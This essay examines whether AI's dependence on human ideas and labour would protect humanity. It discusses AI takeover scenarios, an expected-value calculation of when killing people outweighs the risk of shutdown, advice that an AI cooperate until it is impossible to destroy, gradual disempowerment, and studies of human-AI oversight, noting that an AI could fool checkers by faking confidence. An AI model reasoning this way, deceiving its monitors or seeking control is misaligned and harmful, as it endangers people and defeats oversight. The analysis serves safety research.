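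An AI that kept people alive might not treat them well. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values symmetry and, by some strange standard, finds people the most symmetrical things of all. It still wouldn't leave today's people free, because it could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones using as few resources as possible. Farmers who wanted eggs put hens in terrible conditions, and breeders who wanted meat produced chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Butler, by contrast, had argued that the machines would be kind to people because people were kind to their cattle and sheep.

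The comparison with hens works less well for ideas than for symmetry, because a hen can lay eggs in a cage, while a researcher needs instruments, colleagues and recent results, and probably thinks badly when frightened. An AI that wanted original hypotheses might have to give its researchers decent lives and a fair amount of freedom. It would still have reasons to decide what they worked on and to stop them from studying how to shut it down.

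### What could replace living people

An AI could also get the benefit of different ways of thinking from other AIs. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more varied than people and cheaper to run. They are replying to the suggestion that people will always be useful because they think differently from machines.

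Today's AI falls well short of that, since even models from different companies tend to converge on similar ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that doctors working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, but the Max Planck team found that adding doctors to a group of models improved its diagnoses. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is therefore a prediction about much more capable systems. It is reasonable, because an AI that understood how minds work could deliberately create minds that differ in ways human biology and culture don't allow.

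Stored human knowledge is already available as a substitute for living people. The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiment relied on published research, which they could have read whether or not its writers were still alive. Unwritten knowledge is harder to replace, so an AI would have a reason to keep the people who had it alive, at least until it had questioned them or watched them work.

A more advanced AI might simulate people. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) tries to persuade AI systems that killing humanity is against their interests. It suggests that an AI could use uploads, or digital copies of human minds, as parts of itself. If such copies worked, an AI could have human ideas without biological people. Nobody knows how to make them, so they may arrive much later than AI that has no use for human ideas.

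### When help is not worth the risk

An AI can lose more than it gains by keeping people alive, even if they are useful to it. The risk they pose may be a bigger drawback than the resources needed to feed and house them. One reader commenting on an essay about this argument thought a rogue AI's two biggest threats would be people discovering what it was doing and people building a rival AI.

Suppose an AI has a research programme that will take ten years with human ideas and 11 without them. Suppose also that people have a 2 percent chance each year of shutting it down. Over the ten years, the chance that they succeed is:

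> 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent

An AI that could safely get rid of people would probably accept an extra year of work to avoid an 18 percent chance of losing everything. If the attempt were more than 18 percent likely to fail and get the AI shut down, leaving people alone would be safer, at least until the AI found a better method.

Turchin thinks this is how an AI should reason while people can still turn it off. He argues that, for such an AI, the danger from people matters about a billion times more than the value of the atoms in their bodies, but that any attempt at mass killing would provoke fierce resistance. The AI would do better to cooperate until it had become impossible to destroy, and then it would not need to kill anyone for its own safety. The advice is sensible, but an AI that followed it would end up able to do as it liked with people.

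Losing human ideas would also do an AI much less harm than losing human labour. Its power stations and data centres would eventually fail without technicians, whereas a lack of human hypotheses would only slow its discoveries. That delay would matter only if the AI still wanted to make discoveries, and an AI that already had the technology to achieve its goals might have little use for more science from anyone.

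### The best defence of the argument

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, the essay that the reader was commenting on, makes a better case based on labour. Its author worked on hardware for Google's data centres and thinks most people underestimate how often machines break. Repairs depend on parts from all over the world, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone would also destroy the economy that kept it running. Replacing that economy would be slow and risky. Keeping people alive is also a hedge, because some disasters would destroy computers but not people.

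For these reasons, the essay estimates a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AI if somebody builds human-level AI by 2070. The prize competition it was written for had used an estimate of 15 percent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". The essay's author agreed that gradual replacement was possible, but thought it might be a good outcome if people became part machine over a century. A reader asked why an AI would replace people with improved people rather than with robots that obeyed it.

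Another reader doubted that even a sudden attack would be so dangerous for the AI, which would only have to keep enough computers running until robots could take over repairs. To last a decade without maintenance, it could keep many of its drives switched off as spares and store more than three copies of its data. The chips, which are the hardest parts to make, usually outlast the fans, capacitors and spinning disks. But the plan could fail in many ways, since a data centre also needs electricity and cooling. An AI would have to be very confident in its robots to try it, so relying on human labour probably does discourage a sudden attack until robots can replace that labour.

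The other good defence is that an AI can't be sure what it will want from people later, and extinction is hard to reverse. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI by Miller, Häggström and colleagues, points out that the AI could still kill people later, whereas bringing them back would probably take a lot of resources.

Keeping people alive would also take little material for an AI that had spread into space. Turchin estimates that a space habitat would need about ten tons of material per person, or roughly 100 billion tons for everybody. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much. Suppose the AI assigns a 1 percent chance to people one day being worth a millionth of the Earth's mass to it. Their expected value is then a hundred-millionth of the Earth's mass, about 600 times the mass of the habitat.

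This calculation supports keeping only some people alive. A thousand people would need only 10,000 tons and would preserve most of the same option. Housing everybody would take ten million times as much and add very little. Leaving people on Earth could mean forgoing even more material, because an AI in a hurry to build in space might want to use the planet's. Turchin adds that information about humanity would fit into a few milligrams of advanced computer memory. If an AI could recreate people from such records, extinction would no longer be irreversible. Miller, Häggström and colleagues concede something similar when they ask an AI determined to kill people to first make sure it can bring them back.

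Uncertainty also shrinks as an AI learns more. One reader, answering the open letter as an indifferent AI, wrote, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Another worried that an AI persuaded to keep people alive in case they prove useful might not give them lives worth living.

### Protection for two, ten or fifty years

An AI's need for people protects them only while the AI is able to kill them. Before that, they are safe from it anyway. The protection therefore runs from the date when AI could first overpower people to the date when its need for them ends. Nobody knows the first date, so this table tries two, counting from the end of 2026:

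| How long the need lasts | Protection if AI could overpower people from the end of 2030 | Protection if from the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | None | None |
| Ten years | 6 years | 1 year |
| Fifty years | 46 years | 41 years |

AI may well stop needing human hypotheses before it could overpower humanity, which is when that need would start to protect people. Overpowering humanity would probably take plans and technology that people couldn't anticipate, and an AI able to invent those would have little use for human hypotheses. But Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AIs could become dangerous without being much cleverer than people, by making many copies of themselves and coordinating well. AIs like that might still benefit from human ideas.

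If AI needed human-generated hypotheses for only two more years, that need would protect almost nobody. Even an AI already powerful enough to attack would lose little by waiting that long, and its good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

Ten years would be worth much more, because people could use the time to learn how to make AI safe, with help from AI that had a reason to cooperate. But the AI would also have a reason to end its dependence sooner, since waiting for people slows it down. If AI's share of the work takes almost no time, the total time depends on the share that still needs human insight. Cutting that share from 50 to 25 percent doubles the speed of research, and cutting it from 50 to 1 percent makes research 50 times faster. (Sotala and Yampolskiy say 99 times, but their assumptions imply 50.) An AI could also end its need for human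 labour sooner by nudging people towards robotics research, as a reader of the data-centre essay suggested. The essay proposes watching for fully automated data centres that can run without a global supply chain as a sign that this need is ending.

If Lee is right about how long AI will need human labour, that need could protect people for fifty years, but the need for human ideas could hardly protect them for that long. The protection would cover only the people who did the work, and their number would fall as robots improved. Even if it covered everyone, a 40-year-old today could live to 90 under it, but a child born this year would be only 50 when it ended.

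## Plans that rely on human input for influence or oversight

AI's need for human input could also protect people when no AI is hostile. People have some influence over governments, companies and laboratories that need their work, and those who understand the research can catch an AI's mistakes. Both protections could weaken as AI stops needing human ideas.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI rebelling. At present, people steer institutions directly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

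A government funded by taxes on its citizens does better when those citizens are productive, which gives it a reason to pay for schools. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and many might come to need their citizens less and become less responsive to them too.

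This outcome could arise without anyone wanting it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow or shrink. Competing states face the same pressure. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that would slow its spread. People might end up rich but with no say in where society is going. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

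### The leverage that comes from having ideas

Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, but note that similar arguments apply to research. If a company's biologists refuse to work on a dangerous virus, the company has to persuade them, replace them or drop the project.

The strength of such a threat depends on what the company would lose without the scientists. Suppose a project would take 12 months with AI alone and 10 months if scientists also contributed hypotheses. By withholding their ideas, the scientists can threaten a delay of two months. If better AI cuts those times to 12 weeks and 11 weeks, they can threaten a delay of only one week. They lose this leverage once using their ideas costs the company more than the time saved is worth.

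Scientists who supply ideas also have influence without making threats. They can leave out a line of work that looks dangerous, and they know early where the research is heading. If an AI proposes the hypotheses and chooses among them, people may learn about a new direction only when they read the results.

Laboratory workers would keep some leverage for as long as AI needed them for physical work, since a technician can refuse to grow a virus whether a person or an AI proposed the experiment. Mathematicians and AI researchers have less of this leverage because most of their work is done on computers.

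### Money, law and ownership

People can control research without supplying any ideas. Funders choose projects, governments can ban experiments, and the owners of the computers can switch them off. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

However, scientists themselves have little of this power. If nobody needs a biologist's ideas, the biologist can still vote, but the company's owners no longer have to listen.

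Tom Davidson raises a related objection to the whole argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that if AI does what its owners want, they receive the income from its work, and officials keep their powers. The danger is then that a few people will have most of the power, rather than that humanity will lose it. Davidson guesses that the world is about ten times more likely to suffer either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI than to have well-aligned AI leave everyone powerless.

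Ownership may not be secure. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. If people lived on dividends and benefits instead of wages, a government could take away their whole income by changing the rules, and they could not strike in protest.

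People can also keep legal authority after losing practical control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people handing decisions to automated systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they have no practical way to challenge the results. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. That precedent is only partly reassuring to people who believe in gradual change, because Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament over royal power and was beheaded in 1649.

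People might also resist AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues', in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, possibly before it happens. Scientists would benefit from acting early, because they could bargain for a say over research while laboratories still need their ideas. If they wait, a strike will achieve less, because AI will be able to do their work.

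Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish or incompetent and an AI that shared their goals might get them more of what they want. Patients who need a cure have little reason to care who thought of it, but they need to know whether the AI shares their goals, and finding out requires oversight.

### Checking AI's work together

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI, even AI that outperforms human experts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, propose taking advantage of the different mistakes that people and AI make. In their main method, an AI checker decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people.

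Suppose a laboratory wants to check 1,000 claims from AI-written papers. The AI checker is confident about 800 of them and judges 760 of those correctly. It is unsure about the other 200 and would get 140 right, for a total of 900. The result then depends on how people handle the 200 uncertain claims:

| Who decides the 200 uncertain claims | Correct out of 200 | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
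| The AI | 140 | 900 |
| People, using their own judgment | 160 | 920 |
| People who copy the AI on a random half | 150 | 910 |
| People who always copy the AI | 140 | 900 |
| People who find the same claims hard and do worse than the AI | 130 | 890 |

People can improve the total even if they would do worse than the AI across all 1,000 claims. But they never see the 40 claims that the AI judges confidently and wrongly. An AI could exploit this by appearing confident about a false result, which people would then not check.

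Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the method on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Their AI checker judged 87.7 percent correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Letting people decide those 280 raised the overall score to 89.3 percent.

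The score rose to 91.3 percent when people could see search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Practice may explain part of this second gain, because participants from earlier rounds could return. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates both results slightly.

Tests on a wider range of tasks have been less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 percent alone and 69.3 percent in the best combination with people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of all questions.

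*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. People scored 62.5 percent and the model Sonnet scored 65.3 percent. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 percent. But the 260 set-ups tested for choosing between human and AI answers scored on average 0.3 points lower than relying only on whichever source was more accurate. People were often right when the AI was wrong, but none of the methods reliably identified those cases.

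All three studies recruited ordinary people online. Experts might correct more of an AI's mistakes in their own field, but they would cost more.

### When people copy the AI or make the same mistakes

Help from AI can make people worse at catching its errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right on 36.7 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Among people who saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet, that figure was 20.6 percent. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of all questions, so this is the most that people could have added to its score:

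> without help: 36.7% × 34.7% = 12.7 points
>
> with help: 20.6% × 34.7% = 7.1 points

People's overall accuracy was 62.5 percent without help and 61.7 percent with it. A lab that looked only at those figures would hardly have noticed that people with help did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong, because they did better on the ones it got right. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change. But Jain and colleagues also found that people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Showing people only the search results and quotations avoided this.

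People and AI can also make the same mistakes independently. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, so a person was a more useful second opinion than another company's model. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at recognising sabotage that resembled everyday fraud, while AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations.

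People also have less influence when they copy the AI's ideas. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with autonomous AI. These teams might outperform people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. A scientist on such a team who accepts everything the AI proposes may keep their job but have little effect on the research.

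Jain and colleagues think oversight will need people even if AI becomes better than them at checking, partly because people are the authority on what they want. Even if AI eventually becomes smart enough to predict human behaviour in new situations, as a reader of an earlier post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected, somebody would still have to compare some of the predictions with what people really wanted.

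### Judging ideas and producing them

People can often judge an idea that they could not have produced. Mathematicians quickly verified AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which no person had found. A laboratory can likewise test a hypothesis without knowing how anyone came up with it. Oversight could therefore outlast the need for human hypotheses, perhaps by many years.

Judging an answer is harder when no proof or quick experiment can settle whether it is right. An AI might take a few minutes to write a long argument that its successor is safe, and experts might need weeks to find any flaw in it. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI could help people assess answers beyond their own ability by supplying evidence, tests and smaller questions that people can check. This helps only if the smaller questions cover everything that could be wrong with the original answer.

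Good judgment may also depend on experience doing research. In the Stanford experiments, reviewers noticed some practical weaknesses only after other researchers had carried out the projects. People who stop doing research may gradually lose their sense of where projects go wrong.

The plans need different abilities:

| Plan | Do people have to produce useful ideas? | Do people have to judge AI's ideas? |
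|---|---|---|
| Gain leverage by withholding ideas | Yes | No |
| Follow where research is heading by proposing it | Yes | Partly |
| Control research through money, law and ownership | No | Yes, to use that control well |
| Check work together with AI | No | Yes, especially where the AI is wrong |
| Require human approval | No | Yes, or approval becomes a formality |

### What the responses would cost

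Slowing the automation of research would preserve scientists' leverage for longer and allow more time to improve oversight, but it would also delay the benefits of that research. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean about 5,000 more deaths. Countries would also have to act together. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some hold back, the most powerful economies may be in the countries where people have the least influence.

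Governments could instead require a person to approve important research decisions, even after AI had become better at making them. Jain and colleagues see "little rationale" for keeping people in most decisions if AI alone consistently does better. But such a rule can be worth keeping if it prevents rare disasters. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, human approvers wrongly reject 50 good ones and stop one that would have been catastrophic. AI alone would have made fewer mistakes, but the rule is still worthwhile if the catastrophe would have done more harm than the 50 projects would have done good.

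As AI gets faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of research time. If AI takes eight days to run a round of experiments and approval takes two, approval is a fifth of the total time. If AI cuts its part to one day, approval is two thirds of the total, and a competitor that doesn't require approval works three times as fast. Requiring approval only for new research directions, rather than every experiment, would reduce the delay but give people fewer chances to notice a problem.

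Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A company could technically comply by employing someone who approves everything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which institutions remove human judgment because it is slow, people lose the ability to make such decisions, and eventually they can't challenge the AI's decisions.

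Training people to judge AI research could help prevent that. In Jain and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent between the first and last rounds. The researchers attribute this to practice, though some of the less accurate people may have dropped out. Learning to judge a research programme takes much longer than learning to check a sentence. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, after the median dates that Cotra and Greenblatt give for parity in AI research.

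The trained judges would probably also have to keep doing some research themselves, even when AI could do it faster and more cheaply. Companies have little reason to pay for that. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend less on human skills as soon as they foresee automating the work, which makes automation harder to avoid. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls it "capability debt" when an organisation keeps its output up while letting its staff's skills, reviewing and apprenticeships decline. Governments may therefore have to pay for the training. They could raise money through a progressive tax on AI revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest could subsidise human work in important sectors.
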